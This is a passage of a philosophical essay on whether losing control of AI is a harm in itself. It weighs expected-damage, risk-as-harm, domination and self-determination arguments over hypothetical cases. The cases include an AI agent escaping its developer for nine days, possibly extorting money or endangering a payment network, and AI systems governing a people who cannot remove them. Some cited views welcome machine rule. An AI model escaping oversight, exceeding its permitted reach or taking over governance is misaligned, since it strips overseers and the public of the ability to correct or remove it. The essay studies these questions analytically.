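An escaped agent that has done nothing yet is still dangerous, and most people who worry about losing control of AI worry about what could happen next. Defenders of the consequence view can put a monetary value on that risk. This explains a good deal, including why few people mind handing routine tasks to machines, but the value falls to zero once an escape has ended safely. This leaves open whether the danger itself harmed anyone.

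### Expected damage

An escape can end in many ways, and the expected damage is the total over all of them:

E = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

Here d₁ and p₁ are the damage and probability of one outcome, d₂ and p₂ are those of another, and so on for all n outcomes.

Suppose the agent in case A was more dangerous than the earlier examples assumed, and over its nine days at large had a 1 per cent chance of bringing down a payment network, at a cost of $5 billion. That risk adds 0.01 × $5 billion, or $50 million, to the expected damage. Including the $50,000 from the smaller loss in the earlier example, the total is still about $50 million. This equals the actual damage in case C, although nobody in A lost any money.

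Strictly, the probabilities should measure how much the escape raised the risk. If the network had a 0.2 per cent chance of failing in those nine days anyway, and the escape raised it to 1 per cent, the escape added only $40 million of expected damage. From here on, the 1 per cent refers to the increase.

Measuring A and C in the same unit lets a company compare them. If it cares only about the average result, it should be willing to spend as much on preventing an escape like A as on preventing an error like C. Someone who dislikes putting a price on death can do a similar calculation in lives.

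The consequence view also avoids counting the same loss twice. Suppose a burglar walks in through an unlocked door and takes $1,000 worth of jewellery. An insurer who listed the unlocked door as another loss would be counting the theft again, because the only thing wrong with leaving the door unlocked was that it might let in a burglar. On the consequence view, anyone who grades D as worse than C only because D's agent was loose makes the same mistake.

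On this view, D can still be worse than C, but only because of other damage that might follow. If D's agent is as dangerous as A's, then every day it keeps running after the $50 million loss adds expected damage that C doesn't have. The escape may also reveal a fault that nobody has fixed. If that fault leaves a 5 per cent chance of another escape like A within a year, it adds $2.5 million in expected damage.

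The consequence view's best feature may be how it handles ordinary delegation. Suppose a company's clerks lose $2 million a year to errors and fraud when they pay its bills. The company replaces them with a system that loses $500,000 a year, but nobody can step in while it runs overnight. The company has given up some control, and its expected damage has fallen by $1.5 million a year. Hardly anyone would say the company is harmed every night. A defender of the in-itself view can agree, since paying bills is very different from running one's own life, but she then has to say where delegation becomes harmful. On the consequence view, it becomes harmful when the expected damage starts to rise.

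A weakness of this argument is that expected damage depends on probabilities that people often have to guess. The $50 million in C is a recorded loss, whereas the $50 million in A depends on an estimate that the chance of disaster was 1 in 100. If the chance was 1 in 10,000, the expected damage was $500,000, and there have been far too few escapes to tell which figure is right. This uncertainty makes expected damage easy to manipulate, but it doesn't show that losing control is bad for any reason besides the risk it creates.

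Case B is a harder test because its people are richer and healthier than before, so handing over power has reduced damage so far. But suppose the systems have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of starting to govern disastrously. Over a century the chance is nearly 10 per cent, and the people would have no way to replace the systems, whereas they could have voted out a disastrous government. On these figures B is a serious hazard, even though nothing has gone wrong. If someone could guarantee that the systems would govern well for ever, no expected damage would remain, and on the consequence view nothing would be wrong with B. Until someone can, it also matters how much keeping the choice open is worth, which is the subject of option value.

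### Grading before and after the event

Expected damage changes as an incident goes on. In case A, it is $50 million at the moment of escape. If the danger is the same every day, the agent has about a 0.11 per cent chance of causing the disaster each day, so each day it is at large costs about $5.6 million in expected damage. The $200,000 data-centre shutdown from the earlier example would then pay for itself in about an hour, even for a manager who counts only damage.

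When the developer switches the agent off, the expected damage drops to zero. If a company added A's $50 million to C's in its annual report, it would report $100 million of damage in a year when people lost $50 million.

But the earlier figure of $50 million wasn't a mistake. If a hundred escapes like A each have a 1 per cent chance of the $5 billion disaster, on average one will end in disaster, which works out at $50 million per escape. An official who grades each escape only after it has ended will record zero for every safe one and $5 billion for a disaster. There is more than a one-in-three chance that all hundred will end safely, in which case the official will record only zeros, although the danger was just as great.

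The right figure therefore depends on what the grade is for. Engineers deciding what to do on the fourth day need the expected damage over the days ahead. A statistician adding up the year's losses needs the actual damage. Someone reviewing the developer's decisions should use the odds the developer could have known at the time, because a reckless decision is still reckless if it happens to cause no damage.

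Those odds are hard to establish. Suppose investigators discover a month later that the agent's password for the payment network had expired before the agent escaped, so it could never have caused the disaster. Was the risk 1 per cent or zero? Stephen Perry, in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights*, argues that ordinary facts and science can't settle what risk one person has imposed on another, because the answer also depends on what someone in that position ought to have known, which is partly a moral question. If the developer couldn't reasonably have known about the password, then on this approach it imposed a 1 per cent risk. If it should have checked, the answer is less clear, since a check would have shown that the network was safe.

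### Does a risk that comes to nothing harm anyone?

In Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Beth drives home drunk, swerves and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian on the pavement who never notices her. Rowe thinks it plausible that Beth wrongs Adam but denies that the risk harms him. Philosophers call this a pure risk because it never turns into injury or loss. Rowe's definition also requires that the person at risk doesn't know about it. In case A, everyone who depended on the payment network and never heard about the agent is in Adam's position.

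The requirement that Adam doesn't know matters because a risk can also harm people by frightening them. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, imagines someone who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The gun doesn't fire. If the housemate finds out the next morning, she may be terrified, buy a lock for her door or move out. These are real harms, but they are effects of the risk and might not have happened. If news of the escape in case A got out, people might lose sleep or spend money on protecting their accounts, and anyone who holds the consequence view could count those harms.

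Fear is a poor measure of risk, though, because it depends on what people believe. They might fear an agent whose password had expired and feel safe from one that was about to empty their bank accounts. People also can't fear a danger they don't know about, so anyone who wants to show that the whole public was harmed in A has to show that the risk itself made people worse off.

Claire Finkelstein, John Oberdiek and Adriana Placani have tried to show this. According to Rowe, all three use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to a legitimate interest. They disagree about which interest a risk sets back.

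Finkelstein's answer is that people have an interest in avoiding unwanted risks. In her example, an airline passenger flies in a plane whose owner has failed to repair the engine. The passenger would rather not be in a group of people with a raised chance of dying, and the owner has put her in one. Frustrating this preference leaves her worse off even if the plane lands safely. On this view, the escape in A harmed everyone who would have objected to the risk, starting on the first day, and shutting the agent down didn't undo the harm.

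One objection is that this account makes harm far too common. Everyone who drives to work exposes pedestrians to a small risk they would rather avoid, and so would count as harming them. The account also leaves out babies. They have no preferences about payment networks or aeroplanes, but it is surely wrong to endanger them.

Bowen objects that most people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury or loss, so frustrating that wish doesn't harm them if neither happens. He gives the example of a man who wants snow in the mountains only so that he can go skiing. It snows, but the man never goes, and Bowen thinks the snow did him no good. Bowen allows that some people might dislike risk for its own sake, but then the escape in A would harm them but not their neighbours, which he finds very odd.

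The risk is also hard to measure. Finkelstein treats it as a frequency, the share of people in a group who suffer the injury, but everyone belongs to many groups. Among firms that share a server with an escaped agent, perhaps one in ten would lose money, while among all firms in the country the figure might be one in a million. The same firm could then prefer to avoid the risk when it is counted in the first group and not mind it when it is counted in the second. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, thinks regulators have no moral basis for relying on frequencies of this kind. He also opposes legal liability for merely imposing such a risk, at least if liability requires harm.

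Zhou (2024) defends Finkelstein's approach in *Undesirably risky affairs*, arguing that people exposed to unwanted risks can suffer harm, but acknowledges that this position is widely unpopular.

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that imposing a risk on people can harm them by reducing their options. He compares it to laying a trap on a path. The trap makes it unsafe to walk there, so it takes away an option even if nobody steps in it or knows about it. Oberdiek borrows his idea of autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that a person can run her own life only if she has a sufficient variety of acceptable options. A risk that removes safe options can therefore set back her autonomy even if it never injures her or costs her money.

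Oberdiek accepts that not every risk reduces autonomy. A real trap in a remote forest, he writes, doesn't reduce the autonomy of someone who lives and works in a city. In case A, a shopkeeper who took card payments over the threatened network had one fewer safe way to do business for nine days, even if she never knew it. Someone who had no dealings with the network lost no such option. So on Oberdiek's account, the risk in case A reduced some people's autonomy but not others', depending on how far the agent could reach and how many alternatives people had.

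Bowen points out that the sleeping victim in his example isn't choosing anything when the trigger clicks, so it is hard to say which option the shooter has taken away. A reviewer of Oberdiek's work on Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, objects that risks limit options only metaphorically, since in some cases the victim has as many choices as before. For a severity scale, the bigger difficulty is that Oberdiek's comparison depends on the possibility of injury rather than its probability. A trap that works half the time and one that works once in 200 times both make the path unsafe, but an account that gave them the same weight couldn't distinguish a very dangerous AI escape from a slightly dangerous one.

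Placani appeals to dignity, arguing that people have an interest in being treated in a way that respects their moral worth, and that someone who deliberately exposes them to harm without their consent sets back that interest. She limits her account to intentionally imposed risks, so an accidental escape would not harm anyone on her view. But suppose the developer knew on the second day that it could stop the agent for $200,000, and chose to let it run. From that day, the people the agent endangered might have a complaint about their dignity.

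Rowe doubts that the risk contributes anything to this explanation. Suppose Beth points a revolver at Adam and pulls the trigger, believing that it holds one live round when the round is actually a blank. She has shown as much contempt for his life as if the round had been live, but he was in no danger. So if her contempt harms him, the risk isn't what harms him. Bowen adds that exposing people to danger seems disrespectful because we already owe it to them not to do so, so the disrespect can't explain why we owe it.

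The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a reason more closely tied to control. According to Bowen, Lazar argues that people who depend on luck to escape wrongful harm have less control over their lives and so less autonomy. This fits Chin and colleagues' definition, which doesn't count getting what you want by luck as control. For nine days in case A, the public kept its money partly because the agent happened not to attack. Bowen thinks Lazar's argument faces the same objections as Oberdiek's. Lazar's argument also leaves open how much control people had over their safety before the escape, since anyone who uses a payment network already depends on many things they can't influence.

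### Two objections to risk as harm

Rowe's general objection is that a probability can't interfere with anybody's interests. If the risk is only Beth's belief that the gun might go off, it is in her mind and can't affect Adam. To test the alternative, that the risk exists in the world, Rowe imagines a machine that holds twenty lottery balls and is connected to a gun pointed at Adam. The gun will fire if the machine releases ball 13. It releases a different ball, and Adam knows nothing about it.

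If the risk itself harmed Adam, the harm would have to begin when Beth presses the button and the balls start to spin. Setting up the machine didn't put him at risk, because nobody had switched it on, and once a ball has come out, there is no risk left. But suppose a perfect predictor can already tell that ball 13 won't come out. Someone looking after Adam's interests who knew of the prediction wouldn't pay anything to stop the machine, so Rowe concludes that the spinning balls don't harm him.

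Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that Rowe has the wrong idea of objective risk. Stefánsson takes the objective probability of an event to be the best judgement that anyone could make, given all the relevant facts. If a perfect predictor can be certain that ball 13 won't come out, then the probability is zero and Adam was never at risk, so the example doesn't show that risks are harmless. If nobody could possibly be certain, Adam was at risk from the moment Beth pressed the button, and she harmed him then. Risk in this sense doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Stefánsson compares it to temperature, which can make a run unsafe whether or not the runner has checked a thermometer.

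This is a good answer to the complaint that risks exist only in the mind, but it less clearly shows that risks are harms. The runner's interest in safety may be only an interest in not collapsing. If so, she loses nothing when she faces a risk of collapse but doesn't collapse.

Stefánsson's definition is also awkward for anyone grading incidents, because the more investigators learn about why a disaster didn't happen, the more often they may have to conclude that there was never much risk. If the agent's password had expired, for example, the best possible judgement on the first day would have been that the network was safe, so the risk was zero and nobody suffered a harm. Perry's approach avoids this problem because what the developer ought to have known doesn't change when investigators learn more.

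Bowen's own general objection is that treating risk as a harm leads to double counting when the risk turns into injury. Suppose an electric shock does 100 units of harm, and one victim has a 50 per cent chance of receiving it and the other a 25 per cent chance. If risk is itself a harm in proportion to its size, they have already suffered 50 and 25 units. Once both receive the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, although most people would say that the same shock has harmed them equally. The consequence view avoids this double counting. If risk counted as a harm, case D would be worse the more likely its $50 million loss had been beforehand, even though the victim lost the same amount.

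Finkelstein's solution is that the injury, when it happens, absorbs the harm of the risk, so both victims end up with 100 units of harm. Bowen replies that the shock then adds 50 units for one victim and 75 for the other, which seems wrong because it is the same shock.

Finkelstein's arithmetic would make sense for an insurer. An insurer who had set aside 50 for one client and 25 for another would have to find another 50 and another 75 when both claims came in. But the money set aside is a forecast. If there is no claim, the insurer releases it, just as the developer's expected damage in A goes back to zero. Finkelstein needs the harm of the risk to disappear when the injury happens but to remain when it doesn't, and Bowen sees no principled reason for this difference.

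### Wrong, but not harmful

Bowen, Rowe and Perry all deny that risk is itself a harm, or at least that it often is, but they can still hold that Beth acted wrongly. Parr and Slavny (2019) argue in *What's Wrong with Risk?* that if it would be wrong to do something to a person, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it, for closely related reasons. On this view, Beth acts wrongly because she might have run Adam over, whether or not missing him caused some smaller injury. They think this explanation also works in a deterministic world, where it was already settled that she would miss, and they argue that the accounts based on harm and autonomy fail there.

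On this approach, the developer in case A may have wronged the people who relied on the network, but it didn't harm them. After the agent is off, the $50 million can still help to show how serious the wrong was, though it no longer measures how much anyone lost. Exposing people to a likelier or larger loss is worse if everything else is the same.

One difficulty is identifying which right the developer violated. On the Interest Theory of rights, which Bowen calls the dominant theory, a person has a right only if her well-being is important enough to place someone else under a duty. If the risk leaves her no worse off, it isn't obvious what the right protects. A natural reply is that the duty protects her from losing her money, and that a careless developer can breach it even if, by luck, she loses nothing.

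Negligence law mostly denies compensation to people who were put at risk but escaped injury. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, note that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries. They quote Finkelstein's remark that "there can be no damages if no one has been harmed", so it matters to her whether risk counts as harm. *Unrealized Torts* (2002) gives a further reason to reject claims for risk alone: negligence law requires people to take care not to injure others, and doesn't impose a separate duty to avoid creating risks.

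Some scholars want to change this. Al-Obaidi's *Infliction of Precarity* (2026) proposes a new legal claim for people whom others make persistently more vulnerable to harm. He bases it on a dignity interest in keeping one's capabilities and opportunities secure. It is doubtful that nine days of danger from an agent nobody outside the company knew about would count as persistent vulnerability. Case B would fit better if its systems might fail, because the people in it could never remove the danger.

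A state doesn't need any of these theories to fine a drunk driver who hits nobody, and it could fine a careless AI developer in the same way. But this approach makes the verdict on A depend on the developer's conduct. If the agent escaped through a flaw that no reasonable precaution would have caught, and the developer did everything it could to stop it, then the developer wronged nobody, though the public was in danger for nine days. A careless developer whose agent escaped in the same way and posed the same danger would have done wrong. Anyone who thinks losing control was equally bad in both cases, even after both ended safely, needs a reason other than the risk.

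## The argument from self-determination

Some people would object to case B even if they were certain that the AI systems would always govern well. Since that assumption leaves no risk to object to, their complaint is that the people of the country have lost the power to decide their own affairs. Philosophers call this power self-determination, or autonomy in the case of a single person.

The argument that losing it is a harm in itself has three premises:

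1. Deciding one's own affairs is good for people in itself, and not only as a way of getting other things.
2. Losing control of an AI system can take this power away from people.
3. Anyone who loses something that was good for her in itself has suffered a harm, whatever else she gains.

If all three are true, the people of B have been harmed although nobody has suffered any damage. The argument doesn't cover every loss of control, because an agent can escape without anyone losing a say in anything.

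### Is a say worth having for its own sake?

Case B could have two versions in which the laws, incomes and hospitals are the same and always will be. In the first, the people could replace the systems at the next election but never want to, and in the second they couldn't replace them. Someone who would rather live in the first, even with all risk ruled out, values the power to replace the systems for its own sake.

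Most people would probably choose the first country, but a defender of the consequence view can explain this without giving any value to the power itself. People know that rulers who start well often end badly, and they may not set that knowledge aside when told to imagine systems that never fail. They may choose the first country because they still suspect they will need a way out. It is hard to design a thought experiment that excludes this explanation, so the preference is weaker evidence than it seems that the power matters in itself.

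In a country with 30 million voters, the chance that a single vote decides a national election is close to zero, so losing the vote hardly changes what any one person can bring about. Someone who thinks losing control of an AI system is a harm in itself therefore has to say that self-determination is valuable as something people have together, or that an equal share in it matters to each of them even though the share is tiny.

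The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives a more direct reason to count the loss as a harm in itself. She lists ten capabilities that belong to a good and dignified life and treats them as ends rather than means. One is control over one's environment, which includes the rights to take part in politics, to work and to own property. On her account, the people in case B lack part of a good life however well they live otherwise, while nobody in case A loses any of these rights.

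Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, makes the much stronger claim that no reward could adequately compensate people for losing control over their own lives. He imagines an AI system that is far more intelligent than people and acts in their best interests. Those who follow it do better than those who decide for themselves, so people hand over one decision after another until the system is in effect humanity's guardian. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a judge transfers an adult's power to run her own life to someone else.

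Krook's main support is the example of the "happy slave". Slave owners in the American South claimed that the people they enslaved were happy, and that food, shelter and education made up for their lost freedom. Krook answers with Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy. This is a good reply to the slave owners, but it is awkward for Krook, because someone who thinks that freedom matters only for its effects can point to the unhappiness. Krook needs an example of a person who really is happy without freedom and has still lost something, but he has concluded that no such person exists.

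His other example is the pop singer Britney Spears. Under a conservatorship that lasted from 2008 to 2021, her father controlled her money, her work and her daily schedule while she continued to tour. In 2021 she told the court that she just wanted her life back. The example vividly shows what it is like when someone else makes all your decisions, but it doesn't isolate the case of a kind guardian, because her supporters also objected to how the people in charge treated her. Unlike the people of B, who have nobody to appeal to, she could also go to a judge.

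Few people would accept Krook's claim about small losses. He himself cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Anyone who would give up steering for that added safety accepts a benefit in exchange for some autonomy. Krook worries that a car designed only to prevent harm might refuse to take you to your best friend's birthday party on a rainy night, and that similar systems might go on to choose your job and your partner. The worry about many losses adding up is fair, but it doesn't follow that no single loss can be outweighed. The in-itself view needs only the weaker claim that the loss counts for something when weighed against the gains.

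Some writers would welcome such a future. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* predicts that machines will make more and more of the strategic decisions in companies until they run the world. It argues that this isn't bad, because the machines will play by the rules of capitalist society and cater to people better than people do, "at least for a while". The predicted benefits may not last, and the paper doesn't address whether people would have lost anything if the benefits continued.

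Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's view is harder for Krook to answer. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes him as saying that we want to be the family pet and have someone take care of us all the time. If what is good for a person depends on what she wants, case B harms people who mind it but not people who want what Wozniak wants. If some things are good for people whether or not they want them, as Nussbaum thinks, it harms Wozniak too.

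### Control over oneself and control over others

One proposal in the philosophy of technology is to treat some control over AI as a form of self-control, which has a better claim to be good in itself than control over a tool. A person who uses an AI system to pursue her own goals acts partly through it, so its activity is an extension of hers. An organisation can also act through a system, as when a hospital uses one to help treat patients.

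Some ancient philosophers valued self-control as part of virtue. Kant counted it as part of a person's inner worth, though he thought it unconditionally good only in someone with a good will, and Jeremy Waldron considers it an aspect of human dignity. If control over an AI system is a kind of self-control, it may be good for the same reasons. Losing control of the system would then be a little like losing control of a car while driving drunk.

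On this proposal, the developer in A lost something valuable on the first day, before there was any question of damage. But the comparison with the driver suggests that the loss was a failing rather than a harm. People blame a drunk driver for losing control of his car, but they don't think he has suffered a misfortune apart from the crash. One could say that lacking a virtue is bad for whoever lacks it, but then a severity scale would grade an escape partly by how bad it was for the developer's character, which hardly anyone wants. The proposal also doesn't explain how losing control harms the public, since the agent was never an extension of them.

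The proposal fits case B better. If a people can act as a group, it acts partly through the government it directs and the AI systems that government uses. When the people can no longer direct those systems, they lose control over part of their own conduct. This is close to what self-determination already meant, so the proposal explains the value of a people's self-rule by comparing it with a person's, and it won't persuade anyone who doubts the comparison.

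If control over another person is bad in itself, losing that control can look good. Several philosophers, including Eric Schwitzgebel, Mara Garza and John Danaher, argue that some AI systems are or could become moral persons, or that we should treat them as such if they behave enough like persons. If the agent in case A were a person, its nine days outside control would have been days of freedom, and the worst event in the case might have been the developer switching it off. The developer would have had to choose between the danger of letting the agent go and the wrong of keeping it under full control.

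*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, includes a related argument from advocates of AI rights, who hold that imposing human values on AI systems, our "mind children", would be a kind of forced assimilation. Other philosophers doubt that AI systems will ever have the kind of minds that would make them persons. Some of them still see a problem with lifelike robots, because complete control over something that looks and acts human can represent complete control over a human being.

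None of this reduces the loss in case B. If the ruling systems were persons, they would have a claim not to be anyone's property, but the people they ruled would still have a claim to take part in their own government. Someone who objects to one group having unchecked power over another can object both to people owning such systems and to the systems ruling people unchecked.

### Living under a kind master

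Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, has given the most detailed account of what is wrong with unchecked power. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices that the other is in a position to make, whether or not it ever does. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) applies this account to AI.

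The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Pettit argues that the slave is unfree because the master could step in at any moment, though the slave would count as free if freedom meant only that nobody gets in your way. The slave is also likely to guess what the master wants and do it, so the master controls him without giving an order. Pettit says that freedom requires both open doors and the absence of a doorkeeper who could close one with little difficulty or penalty.

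Interference doesn't always involve domination. A government that taxes its citizens interferes with them, but it doesn't dominate them if they can contest its decisions and remove it. The systems in case B also tax citizens, probably more sensibly, but the citizens can't remove them. On Pettit's account, the citizens have been unfree since they lost that power, however well things have gone.

Luck sets out a version of this argument by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who applied it to a superintelligent AI system that is friendly to people. We should want to be free, and so should not want anything to dominate us. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, so we shouldn't want one to exist. Sparrow considers three ways in which friendliness might help:

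- The system might interfere only when this is in our interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator.
- It might ask us what we want and listen to our deliberations. He answers that the last check on any government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it, and we could not overthrow a superintelligence.
- Its designers might make it unable to act against our interests. Sparrow thinks this would preserve our freedom but doubts that anyone could do it.

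The third possibility matters for case B, which imagines a guarantee of good government. The guarantee could hold because the systems will never want to misgovern or because they are unable to, and on Sparrow's account they dominate the people only in the first case. Life would be exactly the same in both cases, and a defender of the consequence view will say that a difference nobody could ever notice can't make anyone worse off. A defender of the in-itself view can reply that even systems unable to act against people's interests may still overrule their choices.

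Hamilton cites Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who reject Pettit's account of freedom and think that interference is what makes people unfree. Someone with this view can still explain why a slave with a kind master is badly off. Masters die, sell their estates and lose their tempers, so the slave runs a high risk of interference and has to spend his life pleasing his master. The slave's position is harder to judge if we stipulate that the master will never interfere and that the slave knows it, because much of the example's force comes from what we know about real masters.

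Luck's own objection is that Sparrow's argument also applies to God. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God, so by Sparrow's reasoning we should hope that God doesn't exist. Anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God therefore has to reject one of the premises. Luck rejects the claim that we should want complete freedom.

To support this, Luck describes two futures in which humanity, corrupted by technology, decides to destroy alien civilisations to protect its own luxury. In one, a friendly AI system can't act against human interests, and humanity goes ahead. In the other, the system can act against them and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, although the system dominates us. He concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us for the right reasons. He adds an argument from the philosopher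 Anca Gheaus, who thinks parents should keep some unchecked power over their children because removing it would damage the care and intimacy that children need.

The two futures show that domination can be worthwhile for someone else's sake. The aliens gain, and Luck admits that the second future is not better for humanity's own interests at the time. The example of parents is closer to case B because the children themselves benefit. But most children grow up and run their own lives, whereas the arrangement in B is permanent.

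Luck also says that we have to weigh the value of interfering against the harm to our freedom. If there is harm to weigh, people lose something even when the right kind of system dominates them, which is all the in-itself view implies about case B. Luck disagrees with Sparrow about whether this loss is a reason to reject friendly superintelligence.

### Can software dominate anyone?

Pettit's definition requires a party that can interfere "at will", and it is disputed whether software has a will. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram (2022), whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that it doesn't, and that government by algorithm could therefore involve less domination than government by people. An algorithm also leaves officials less room to apply a rule as they please, and its decisions don't depend on hunger, pride or mood. If Sparks and Jayaram are right, the people of case B may be freer than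 they were under their old government. Their position would be a bit like living in a mild climate, which people can't change but which doesn't dominate them.

One reply is that there may be people behind the software. Sparks and Jayaram accept this. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, they think the bank's officials must answer to the public, because otherwise the algorithm may just carry out the will of whoever made it. Hamilton builds his case on this point. He describes a man secretly shopping online for an engagement ring, who has to use a private browser window so that advertisements for rings don't follow him from device to device and spoil the surprise. No one has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to suit a system he has no power over. Hamilton thinks the companies behind such systems also have power over elections, and that governments struggle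 to hold them to account because they operate across borders and change their products quickly.

If a company could still adjust the systems in case B, it would be the master, and this would be a familiar kind of domination carried out with new tools. Case B would also not be a loss of control in the usual sense, because someone would still control the systems.

Another reply is that the argument about wills fits software that applies rules written by people, but the systems in B do much more. Someone running a country has to decide how much to spend on hospitals and when to go to war, and that discretion doesn't disappear when a machine exercises it. A further question is whether a machine that chooses between options to reach a goal has a will. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, discusses an argument that AI systems can't have goals in the relevant sense unless they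 care about something, which may require a body and a place in a social world. He doubts that this argument is decisive, since other ways of being driven by goals may be enough to cause the problems people worry about.

The view that losing control is a harm in itself doesn't depend on whether the AI systems have wills. Either way, the people of B used to have a say in their laws and no longer do. The climate is different, because nobody ever had a vote on it. The argument is therefore more secure if it rests on what the people can no longer do and leaves open whether they have a master.

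### What people lose in cases A, B and D

Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment, so we can say what has happened in each case. He leaves open how bad each kind is.

Domination, in his sense, means that someone has illegitimate power over you, where power is roughly the ability to get you to do things you otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach's power over the team is legitimate because the players have agreed to it and the coach uses it for their benefit. Domination is potential if the power exists but isn't used, and active if someone uses it. Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a good life, for example by getting food and shelter and forming friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

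| | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Potential at most, for nine days | No | No |
| Case B | Yes, if software can dominate | No | Yes, within one country |
| Case D | Potential, as in A; active only if the agent used power over someone | Only if the loss ruined someone | No |

Case A involves very little disempowerment. If the agent could have brought down a payment network, it could perhaps have used that threat to force people to do things. For a few days nobody could have stopped it, and then the developer did. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, and the degree here would be low. The agent's power would also be entirely potential, and Bales acknowledges that some people don't count merely potential power as disempowerment.

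In case D, the same agent costs someone $50 million. If it extorted the money, it actively dominated the victim, but if it corrupted a database, the victim lost money without obeying anyone, much like the victim in case C. So the argument from self-determination gives a weak reason to grade D as worse than C, and only in some versions of D.

In case B the clearest loss is disenfranchisement, which doesn't require a will or even a wrongdoer. Bales has the whole species in mind, so B is a smaller version of what he describes. People in B aren't incapacitated, since they have everything they need for a good daily life. Judgements about B differ so much because it involves no disempowerment if that means losing the means to a good life, but a great deal if it means losing influence over society.

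A common objection to the argument is that most people never controlled the AI system. In case A, the public had no more power over the agent before its escape than after it, so the public didn't lose control when the developer did. Hamilton's examples also support the objection, because a company can fully control an algorithm while the people who use it have no control over it.

A limited reply is that the public had some indirect control over the agent before the escape, because a court could have ordered the developer to switch it off and the developer could have obeyed. After the escape, nobody could have carried out such an order for nine days. People who live under the rule of law have an interest in someone being able to carry out court orders like this. But this is a small loss for most people. A court order can't stop a wildfire either, and it would be odd to call a wildfire a setback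 for self-government.

The objection can also apply to case B. If the country had been a dictatorship, its people had no say to lose. Bales notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a society losing democratic control. The people would still lack a say, and that may be a harm on accounts that treat harm as being in a bad state, even though the systems would not have taken it from them.

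### Handing over control willingly

People often give up decisions without feeling a loss. Voters leave interest rates to a central bank and legal disputes to judges they can't dismiss, and pilots leave much of a flight to the autopilot. If every such arrangement were a harm, self-determination would require people to make every decision themselves, which nobody would want.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, explain why some of these losses don't matter. They think a person can have autonomy in one area of life and lack it in another. A programmer who relies on an AI assistant may lose some of her ability to write code alone, but this may be no problem if the assistant helps her produce better programs. Depending on technology for one task often makes people more autonomous in pursuing larger goals. Buijsman and colleagues think losing control over one's values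 or one's ability to make decisions is much worse.

Central banks also differ from case B in what people can take back. A central bank decides a narrow range of questions, and a legislature can usually change the law that gives it its powers. Similarly, voters' representatives can amend the laws that judges apply, and a pilot can disconnect the autopilot. The difference is partly one of degree, because changing the European Central Bank's mandate would require a new treaty that every member state accepts. That is close to impossible in practice, though not as final as B. A people can give away many decisions and still govern itself if it can take them back.

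This power is of little use if people have lost the skills to exercise it. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study of auditors with similar levels of experience, in which those who had mostly worked with software that supported their decisions were less able to carry out audit tasks. Krook cites a survey by Microsoft researchers of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 uses of generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, though the answers are self-reported and don't show that AI caused the difference. If skills do fade, a country could still have the legal right to dismiss its AI systems long after it had lost the ability to manage without them.

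Suppose the people of B chose their situation in a free referendum. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person isn't free to sell herself into slavery, because by doing so she gives up the freedom that was the reason for respecting her choice. A vote to end all future votes is open to the same objection. A critic can reply that we respect other irreversible choices, such as having children. But parents can still make other decisions, and the referendum would take that ability away from the people of B.

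The vote also has to be the people's own. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that systems which reliably do what people intend can still reduce their power, because people form their intentions partly under the systems' influence. In the paper's simulations, AI systems that neither lied nor coerced anyone could change people's values drastically, even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The models were simple, so they show only that this could happen. Mitelut and colleagues want designers to make preserving people's long-term agency a goal separate from doing what people intend. If the systems in B had been advising voters for years before the referendum, its result would tell us little about what the people would have chosen on their own.

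People may lose control to AI systems without ever voting on it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how humanity could lose its influence without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, companies and governments have less reason to respond to what people want, and voting and consumer choice have less effect. Changes in the economy, culture and politics then reinforce one another until people can't reverse them. In Krook's version, the AI system always acts in people's best interests, but people end up in much the same position.

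In such a process, every company may control every system it uses. No system escapes, and there may be no identifiable day on which the people lost their say. The argument from self-determination is strongest about outcomes like this, but anyone who watches only for systems slipping out of their operators' control will miss them.

### The trespasser who does no harm

Even if the people of B have lost something valuable in itself, someone may have wronged them without harming them. In the best-known example of such a wrong, from Arthur Ripstein's "Beyond the Harm Principle" (2006), a stranger lets himself into your home while you are out, without damaging the lock, and takes a nap in your bed. He puts his own sheets over yours and leaves everything clean. You are no worse off, but he has obviously wronged you.

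Ripstein uses the example against Mill's harm principle, which says that the state may restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. He thinks the law may forbid the nap, although it is harmless, because it violates the owner's independence, which includes being the one who decides what happens in her home.

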